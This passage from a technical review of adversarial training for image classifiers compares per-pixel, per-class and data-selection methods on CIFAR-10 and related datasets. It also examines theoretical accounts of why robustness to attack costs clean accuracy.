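On the large network, these budgets raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.92% to 54.16% for plain adversarial training and from 53.06% to 54.38% for TRADES. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases. The first 80 of 110 epochs used a budget of 4/255, and this easier start may explain part of the gain. But in an earlier test by Ding and colleagues, gradually increasing the budget to 8/255 made almost no difference.

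### A budget for each pixel

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to the same amount, but some pixels affect the answer more than others. In the linear example, the weights are 2 and −1. With a budget of 0.3 on the first input and 0.2 on the second, the attacker can lower the score by 0.8, to zero. With the two budgets swapped, the attacker can lower it by only 0.7, so the answer stays correct.

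*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divided each CIFAR-10 image into quarters and gave three a perturbation budget of 12/255 and the fourth a budget of 6/255. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and PGD accuracy from 46.75% to 47.69%.

Their method, PART, chooses the pixels with a heat map computed from the network's gradients, which shows how much each region contributes to the score for a class. Pixels above a threshold keep the full 8/255, and the rest get 7/255. PART starts after 20 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, since an untrained network's heat map means little. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

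| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.58% | 41.63% |
| With PART | 83.42% | 41.74% |
| TRADES | 78.16% | 45.05% |
| TRADES with PART | 79.36% | 45.97% |

PART weakens the training attack overall, which tends to raise clean accuracy regardless of which pixels it perturbs less. A uniform budget between 7/255 and 8/255 would be a fairer baseline than the uniform 8/255 used in this comparison. The baselines are also weak, since plain adversarial training reached 48.57% under AutoAttack when Gao and colleagues tested it on a network of the same depth.

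A model could learn to rely on the pixels that are perturbed less in training, and a real attacker has no reason to perturb those pixels less. Setting the smaller budget to 7/255 did no measurable harm, but lowering it further reduced robustness somewhat. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for PART, with a budget of 12/255 on the pixels the model relies on and 8/255 elsewhere. Under this attack, PART's accuracy was 37.73%, practically the same as the 37.67% of plain adversarial training.

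### A weight for each class

Average robust accuracy can hide poor robustness in a single class. If nine classes have 52% robust accuracy and the tenth has 20%, the average is still almost 49%. An attacker who needs to disguise one kind of object, such as a stop sign, cares only about the robust accuracy for that class.

These gaps are common. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them. More robust models tended to have wider gaps between their best and worst classes. This is partly because the score cannot fall below zero, so a model with almost no robustness has little room for a gap.

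The obvious remedy is to give the weak class more weight. Suppose a model must tell ten cats from ten dogs under attack, and there are three possible decision boundaries. Each error on a dog adds 1 to the total, each error on a cat adds the cat weight, and training selects the boundary with the lowest total.

| Boundary | Cats correct | Dogs correct | Average | Worst class | Cost, cat weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 5 |
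|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 60% | 30% | **8** | 15 | 36 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 55% | 50% | 9 | **14** | 29 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 12 | 16 | **28** |

Training with equal weights results in A. Doubling the cat weight results in B instead, which raises the worst class's accuracy from 30% to 50% but lowers average accuracy from 60% to 55%. A weight of 5 is too high because it results in C, where dogs become the worst class and both accuracies fall.

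Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Raising the weakest class's share of the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved the worst-class figure while barely lowering the average, but raising it further to 0.25 lowered both, so the right weight is hard to predict.

Their method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), adjusts the weights as training proceeds. It treats training as a repeated game and uses a "no-regret" rule, a kind of rule that over many rounds does almost as well as the best fixed choice. After each epoch, the program measures each class's loss on validation images and sets

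wₖ ∝ exp(η × sum of class k's losses so far).

The overall loss has its own entry in the list, so the average keeps some influence. With η = 0.1, if one class has a loss of 1.5 every epoch and another has a loss of 0.9, the first has 1.8 times the weight of the second after ten epochs and 20 times after fifty.

Li and Liu prove a bound on the worst class's loss, but the bound uses each class's loss at that class's own best epoch. The best epoch for cats may differ from the best epoch for dogs, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the single model that training returns.

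In tests with an 18-layer network, TRADES had an average accuracy of 48.64% under AutoAttack and 21.7% on its worst class. WAT had a lower average, 46.04%, but reached 30.1% on its worst class. Raising η to 0.5 added one more point on the worst class and lowered the average by two. On CIFAR-100, WAT raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 3%, but each class has only 100 test images, so this means only two more images were classified correctly.

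In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the labels instead of the loss weights. Their first experiment used label smoothing, which gave 20% of each label's probability to the wrong classes. They then cut this to 5% for hard classes and raised it to 35% for easy ones. PGD accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed.

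The full method, ABSLD, instead uses a larger robust model's class probabilities as labels. It divides this teacher model's logits by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. After each epoch, ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes whose loss is above average, which sharpens their labels, and raises it for the others.

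Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. RSLAD, which also learns from a teacher but treats all classes alike, is the closest comparison for ABSLD.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.03% | 63.9% | 46.44% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.45% | 67.6% | 48.17% | 25.9% |
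| WAT | 81.07% | 69.4% | 45.97% | 29.5% |
| RSLAD | 82.94% | 66.3% | 51.25% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.04% | 68.1% | 50.25% | 31.0% |

ABSLD raises worst-class robustness by 5.5 points and lowers average robustness by one point. WAT's result is close to the one Li and Liu reported, but TRADES does better on its worst class here, so WAT's lead over TRADES shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.6. Worst-class accuracy can change a lot from one epoch to the next, and Zhao and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint using the mean of its average and worst-class robustness.

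Using sharper labels for hard classes is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that smoothing the labels of hard images improves robustness. A hard class still contains many clear images, and Lee and colleagues were trying to raise average robustness.

Methods for setting perturbation budgets conflict similarly. Zhao and colleagues gave hard classes a larger ε when they combined ABSLD with class budgets, while IAAT and the vulnerability-aware formula give hard examples a smaller ε.

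### Attacking only some examples

Generating attacks takes most of the time in adversarial training. With ten PGD steps, each image needs ten passes through the network for the attack and one for the update. If the program attacks only a quarter of the images but also trains on the clean version of every image, the average falls from 11 passes per image to 3.75.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose that quarter at random, with probabilities proportional to 1 / |gap|, where the gap is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. For three images with gaps of 4, 0.5 and −2, the probabilities on a single draw are 9%, 73% and 18%. The rule therefore favours images near the boundary on either side and seldom picks those that the model gets badly wrong. On CIFAR-10, they report:

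| Images attacked | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, near the boundary | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. That is much less than the number of passes suggests, although the paper calls it nearly a twofold reduction.

The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, but attacking a random quarter of them lowered it by more than seven points. An undefended model kept 11.55% accuracy under this PGD attack, while PGD with the same budget reduced the accuracy of Balaji and colleagues' undefended models to essentially zero. The paper lists AutoAttack among its tests but gives no results for it.

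*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) also attacks only some of the training images, using a simple attack to find the most vulnerable ones. Robustness is comparable, and training is 2 to 3.5 times faster.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue against choosing images by their loss or logit gap. They prove that a classifier can be confident and correct at a point while its output changes arbitrarily fast nearby. This result also weakens the case for vulnerability-aware budgets, which are set by predicting an attack's effect on an image from the model's output at one point.

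Their method compares the logits for an image with those for an altered copy, divides the difference by the size of the alteration, and attacks the 20–30% of images with the highest ratios. They report that it matches or exceeds the robustness of other methods with less training time. A second theorem shows that the ratio never overstates how unstable the model is near the image, provided that the altered copy lies within that neighbourhood. Flipping or cropping an image usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the theorem rarely applies to the copies they use.

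### Attackers and costs

The approaches rest on different assumptions about the attacker, and their computing costs differ widely.

| What varies | Assumption about attacks | Computing cost | Change under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per example | The best training budget may differ from the attacker's real one | One extra forward pass for the formula; two or three PGD runs per image for IAAT | +2.2 points for the formula with plain adversarial training |
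| Budget per pixel | Attacks on pixels the model barely uses matter less | A heat map for each image, which can be reused for ten epochs | +0.1 to +0.9 points |
| Class | The attacker may target the weakest class | Validation losses every epoch for WAT; a robust teacher for ABSLD | Worst class +3.6 to +8.4 points, average −1.0 to −2.6 |
| Images attacked | Resistance learned on some images carries over to the rest | 22% less time in the test by Ye and colleagues | Not reported by Ye and colleagues |

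Only class weighting is designed for an attacker with different aims. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attackers target the weakest class. If a share q of attacks target that class and the rest are spread evenly across all classes, robust accuracy is (1 − q) × average accuracy + q × worst-class accuracy, where both accuracies are measured under attack. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, ABSLD beats RSLAD once q exceeds about 15%, while WAT beats TRADES only above about 38%.

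## Why does resistance to attack cost accuracy on clean inputs?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different, so making a classifier robust would lower its clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Others argue that one classifier could be both accurate and robust, but that training fails to find it because there is too little data or the model is too simple. The TRADES decomposition adds natural error and boundary error together but doesn't show whether both can be low at once, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

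Adding clean images to adversarial training, which otherwise uses none, recovers only part of the lost clean accuracy, so their absence does not seem to explain the whole loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, compared with 92.20% for ordinary training, and lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

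### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the weak ones.

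An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape the conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp / (1 − p) whenever ε ≥ 2η. The proof is easiest to follow with 1,000 typical inputs and a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean ones:

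1. The strong feature agrees with the label in 950 inputs and disagrees in 50. The classifier makes 10 mistakes on the clean inputs.
2. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. Each of the 950 inputs now looks like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature disagrees with its label.
3. The classifier is right about such an attacked input only when it would be wrong about the clean input it resembles. If all 10 mistakes fall among the 50 disagreeing inputs, the error rate there is 20%, so the classifier gets 20% of the 950 attacked inputs right, which is 190.
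4. The other 50 attacked inputs look like clean inputs from the other class whose strong feature agrees. The classifier makes no mistakes on those, so it gets none of the 50 right.

The total is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%, and any other arrangement of the 10 mistakes gives a lower figure. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. At 95%, the classifier can use the strong feature alone and reach 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. The proof covers every classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of the data distribution, so neither more data nor a larger model would help.

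The theorem depends on the condition ε ≥ 2η. The attacker must be able to move each weak feature by the full distance between its two class means to make the attacked features look like those of the other class. If η were 0.09 and ε still 0.06, the average would keep a mean of 0.03y under attack, and the classifier that uses it would be 99.9% accurate on attacked inputs too.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to real data, and the paper's wording on this changed. The 2019 conference version calls the drop in clean accuracy an inevitable consequence of the two goals, while the revised preprint says only that it may be inevitable.

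### Non-robust features

The weak features are non-robust, meaning that they help predict the label on clean inputs but an attacker can reverse them within the budget. In a linear classifier, each unit of weight on feature i raises the score for the correct class by E[y·xᵢ] on average, and the attacker can lower it by up to ε. As a rough threshold, the feature is therefore worth using under attack only if E[y·xᵢ] is at least ε.

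Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. When they used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts.

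It is harder to know how much of a deep network's accuracy on photographs comes from non-robust features. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that an accurate and robust classifier must exist for photographs, because people classify them accurately and don't notice changes within the attack budget. Tsipras and colleagues answer that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. This answer is somewhat persuasive, because the dispute is over the last few points of accuracy, and human performance doesn't show that a model can gain those points without non-robust features.

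### Are the classes far enough apart?

No classifier can be fully robust where the permitted regions of two classes overlap, as with the bird and the deer in the previous section. Such an overlap requires images from the two classes to be within 2ε of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

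| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε once a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value, while ε is usually 8 levels.

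Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose that possible inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class with the closest possible input. An attack of size r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the answer does not change. If 0.212 were the true distance between the CIFAR-10 classes, an image attacked at ε = 0.031 would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. The scores behind this classifier change by at most 1 over a distance of r, and such a limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz condition.

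Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, and they note that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not separated. But the measurements can't rule out the kind of conflict that distribution creates. The normal distributions in the example above overlap, yet a sample from them would easily pass the separation test, because high-dimensional samples are far apart even when the distributions behind them overlap. Among 50,000 inputs, the closest two from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and argue that very close pairs must at least be rare.

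Even if the classes are truly separated, training may not find the perfect classifier. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible image of each class, so a new photograph of a cat is at distance zero from the set of cats. A training program has only a few thousand cats. A new cat could be 0.5 from the nearest of them and 0.3 from the nearest dog, which the measured separation allows, and giving it the label of the nearest training image would then be wrong even without an attack. Yang and colleagues also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that a network can represent such a classifier. They name training as the remaining problem.

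In their tests of trained networks, the difficulty was generalizing to new images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images but only 83.51% on the test images. Under PGD attack, accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. The network had learned to resist attacks on nearly all the images it had seen, but much of this resistance did not carry over to new ones. An ordinary network's clean accuracy was only 6 points lower on test images than on training images.

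Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to make it generalise better, recovered part of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout. It also raised the PGD accuracy of TRADES from 54.37% to 62.41%. A standard remedy for overfitting improved both accuracies, so the network had not yet reached a point where one could rise only if the other fell. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

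### How correct extra data can do harm

Poor generalisation explains why robustness is hard to learn, but not why training for it would make predictions on clean inputs worse. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this can happen even when the true model is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They treat adversarial training as ordinary training with extra, correctly labelled examples.

Their simplest case is a linear model with three weights that predicts a number. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), for which the correct output is 1. This example fixes the third weight at 1 but doesn't determine the first two. Training picks the weights with the smallest norm among those that fit the data, which are (0, 0, 1). The first weight is off by 1 and the others are right.

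Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest solution splits the sum equally, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second was right before and is now off by 0.5. What this costs depends on how much each input varies. Let the average square of the first input be 1 and that of the second be 10:

- Without the extra example, the expected squared error is 1 × 1² = 1.
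- With it, the error is 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75.

Adding a correct example nearly tripled the error on ordinary inputs. The example removed one error, but because training favors small weights, part of the correction went to a weight that needed none and has a larger effect on the error. The extra example would have helped if both inputs varied equally.

The same loss of accuracy can occur when fitting curves. In another example by Raghunathan and colleagues, the true function is a staircase and there are few training points. Ordinary training fits a straight line that stays close to the staircase everywhere. Training on perturbed copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each point, and the smoothest curve that meets this requirement strays far from the staircase where data are scarce.

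By this account, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs disappears once the data cover every direction, because the data then determine all the weights. Adding parameters does not have the same effect, since the loss arises when the model has more free parameters than the data can determine.

### The remedy with unlabelled data

Robust self-training (RST) supplements the labelled data with unlabelled inputs. First, an ordinary model learns from the labelled data and assigns labels to the unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains on all the data, with both a clean and an adversarial loss. The unlabelled data show which directions matter for ordinary predictions, and the second model stays close to the first in those directions.

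In the three-weight example, RST keeps the first two weights summing to 1 but chooses the pair whose predictions differ least from the ordinary model's on typical inputs. The result is (0.91, 0.09, 1), with an expected error of 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 after adding the extra example alone. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, RST never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its error under attack equals its clean error.

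They also tested RST on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, at ε = 8/255 and with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| RST with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
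| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both accuracies rose by several points, so the earlier models were well short of the best possible trade-off. But the theorem's guarantee of no loss in accuracy did not hold for the network. RST was still 4.6 points less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary self-training, which is the fair comparison because it used the same extra images.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how the attack changes the image. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image, accuracy under such attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Images of rotated objects are still natural images, so training on them resembles adding useful data.

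### An exact trade-off curve

Linear regression is simple enough that the best achievable trade-off can be calculated in full. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) assume normally distributed inputs, an output that is a weighted sum of those inputs plus noise, and an attacker whose changes to the inputs are limited in ℓ2 norm. They minimise λ × (standard risk) + (adversarial risk) for every λ ≥ 0, which traces the curve on which neither risk can fall unless the other rises.

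Every point on the curve has the true weights multiplied by a single factor s between 0 and 1. Smaller weights predict less accurately but give an attacker less to work with. Scale the problem so that the noise and the true weights both have size 1. The standard risk is then

SR = 1 + (1 − s)²

and the adversarial risk is

AR = SR + ε²s² + 2√(2/π) · εs√SR.

For ε = 0.5, the values are:

| s | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
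|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true weights) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The adversarial risk is lowest at about s = 0.52, and smaller values of s make both risks worse. Reducing s has quickly diminishing returns, as raising β did in TRADES. Reducing s from 1 to 0.75 lowers the adversarial risk by 0.23 and raises the standard risk by 0.06. Reducing it further to 0.52 lowers the adversarial risk by only another 0.06 and raises the standard risk by another 0.17.

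This trade-off would remain with unlimited data, since the calculation assumes that the true weights are known. The result differs from that of Raghunathan and colleagues because they allow only changes that leave the true model's output the same, which makes the true model perfectly robust. Javanmard and colleagues allow any change within the budget, so even the true model has twice the risk under attack. The trade-off also depends on noise. Without it, the same formulas show no conflict for any ε up to √(2/π), or about 0.8, because s = 1 minimises both risks.

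Javanmard and colleagues also analyze adversarial training with limited data. When there are fewer examples than parameters, adversarial training lowers the standard risk because it shrinks the weights, which reduces overfitting. With many examples, it raises the standard risk, and the results approach the ideal curve.

### The best robust classifier for Gaussian data

A similar calculation is possible for classification when each class follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let the class means be μ and −μ, let both classes have covariance Σ, and let the attacker have an ℓ2 budget ρ smaller than the length of μ. The most accurate classifier on clean inputs is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. The most accurate one under attack has weights

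(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ρ.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses this result and credits earlier work for closely related versions. τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. When Σ is diagonal, feature i has the weight μᵢ / (variance of feature i + τ). Without an attacker, a feature with a small mean can have a large weight if it varies little. Adding τ cuts that weight sharply, because the attacker can shift the feature even if it varies little on its own.

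For example, let the first feature have a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is right 97.7% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, τ is about 0.08.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | (4, 20) | 99.8% | 74.7% |
| Best under attack | (3.0, 2.2) | 98.8% | 93.7% |

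The second feature is non-robust, since the attacker can move it by more than its mean. The robust classifier gives it much less weight and loses about one point of clean accuracy, which more data would not recover. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires a large budget, but here any budget above zero changes the best weights, although a small one changes them only slightly.

The loss of accuracy disappears when both features vary equally. The two sets of weights then differ only in scale, so both classifiers make the same predictions.

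In October 2026, Kumano extended this to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with linear attention that learns in context, meaning that it classifies an item from a new task using labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Training uses many tasks, each with clean examples and an attacked item to classify. The tasks share a mean and covariance but differ by a random rotation, so the network must infer the rotation from the examples.

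Let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Kumano proves that, if the network has at least r layers and unlimited tasks and examples, adversarial training loses clean accuracy exactly when ε > 0 and r ≥ 2. The two-feature example has r = 2, and the equal-variance case has r = 1. Under the same conditions, ordinary training never reaches the best possible robust accuracy.

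Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to distinguish between pairs of image classes they hadn't seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These experiments used finite data, so they can't show that the loss is permanent.

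### Is the model too simple?

Another possibility is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but the model cannot represent it. Nakkiran made this argument in 2019. As Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, recount it, every linear classifier for a particular problem satisfies

(adversarial risk) + (standard risk)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0.

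If γ were 1/2, a linear classifier with a standard risk of 1% would have an adversarial risk of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy to the simplicity of linear classifiers rather than to robustness itself.

In a small invented problem, each input has three numbers. The first is 0.1 times the label, and the other two are 1 or −1 at random, except that their product always equals the label. With ε = 0.2, an attacker can reverse the sign of the first number but not the others. A linear classifier that reads only the first number has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and one that ignores it can reach at most 75% on either measure. More data would not remove this conflict for the linear classifier, but a richer model that can multiply the last two numbers avoids it and gets 100% on both measures.

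Limited capacity probably explains why small networks do badly in adversarial training, but it is a weaker explanation for large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their CIFAR-10 networks resisted attacks on about 93% of the training images, which networks too simple to be robust could not have done.

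In October 2026, Morris and colleagues examined the opposite extreme, a two-class problem in which the classifier can take any form. They compared the decision boundary that is best on clean inputs with the one that is best under attack. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. These bounds assume that both classes have continuous densities that cross at a clear angle at the clean boundary, so that the boundary is well defined.

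The effect on clean accuracy is smaller still. Close to the boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one there adds little error. The extra error therefore grows roughly with the square of the distance the boundary moves. It is proportional to ε² for a smooth boundary and to ε for one with corners. A fully flexible model can be robust to very small changes with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

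The theorem is less reassuring for images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 0.03 the product εd is about 92, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the bound allows very large movements. The finite-data version requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, a number with some 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10.

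### Which costs would shrink?

The accounts differ in what they predict as data and models grow, with ε fixed.

| Account | With more data | With richer models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features (Tsipras and colleagues) | Stays | Stays |
| Gaussian classes (Kumano) | Stays, unless the relevant variances are equal | Stays |
| Linear regression with noise (Javanmard and colleagues) | Starts as a benefit, then becomes a lasting cost | Stays, since the model already has the true form |
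| Model complexity (Nakkiran) | Stays | Shrinks |
| Fully flexible classifiers (Morris and colleagues) | May stay, but is small when ε is small | Already at the limit |
| Finite data (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Shrinks to zero | Can persist without more data |
| Poor generalisation (Yang and colleagues) | Should shrink | Depends on the training method |

Experiments with training sets of different sizes seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, and hurt it when they were plentiful. The two findings may apply to different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues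 that the gap first widens with more data and then closes if attacks are weak, but never closes if they are strong enough to change the true label.

CIFAR-10 has too few labelled images to show whether its gap would close completely or level off above zero. The narrowing gap and the gains from unlabelled images are good evidence that much of the present loss in clean accuracy comes from limited data. They don't rule out a permanent loss of about one percentage point, like the one in the Gaussian example. A loss that small would be hard to detect while robust accuracy is about 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

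## How large is the accuracy cost, and what reduces it?

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without that of a comparable undefended model, so the accuracy cost is hard to see. Bunzel compared all 186 models in VanillaBench, released in July 2026, with undefended models.

### The gap in 186 models

The gap depends on the undefended model chosen for comparison. Bunzel uses several baselines, including the best and median results on public leaderboards and a model with the same architecture as the robust one. The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The table gives the mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

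| Dataset and budget | Best undefended model | Median undefended model | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

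Bunzel found matches for 184 models, but 94 are approximate. Many of the most robust models use WideResNet-70-16, a network with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width. Nobody has published the accuracy of an undefended version, so Bunzel used the figure for the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

On CIFAR-100, this substitution seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. Bunzel reports that the top model has 75.13% clean accuracy and trails its match by 20.21 points, which implies that the match has 95.34%. But 95.34% is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models contain a WideResNet-70-16, and comparing them with 80.75% instead would reduce the mean gap from 17.47 to about 14.0 points, almost the same as the gap for exact matches.

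The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 matches are exact and 29 of the robust models used no additional training data. Even on ImageNet, though, the undefended accuracies come from the networks' original training recipes, and newer recipes give higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel gives 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. This 1.2-point difference is about a sixth of the measured gap.

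Many of the robust CIFAR models also trained on extra or computer-generated images that their undefended counterparts did not use. The accuracy gap between them therefore combines the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the accuracy gained from more data, so it may understate the loss.

The comparison includes no models published after 2024, and averages over all years hide progress. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

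### How common must attacks be?

The break-even rule from the section on the trade-off weight turns these gaps into a share of attacked inputs. Suppose that undefended models fail every attack. This is realistic for strong white-box attacks, since AutoAttack reduces RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 model to 0.0%. A robust model then has the lower expected error once attackers alter more than

gap / (gap + robust accuracy)

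of all inputs. The table uses the same-architecture gaps and the mean robust accuracies. In the last column, an error on an attacked input costs ten times as much as an ordinary one.

| Dataset and budget | Gap | Mean robust accuracy | Break-even share | Break-even share, attacked errors ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 7.59 | 53.44% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
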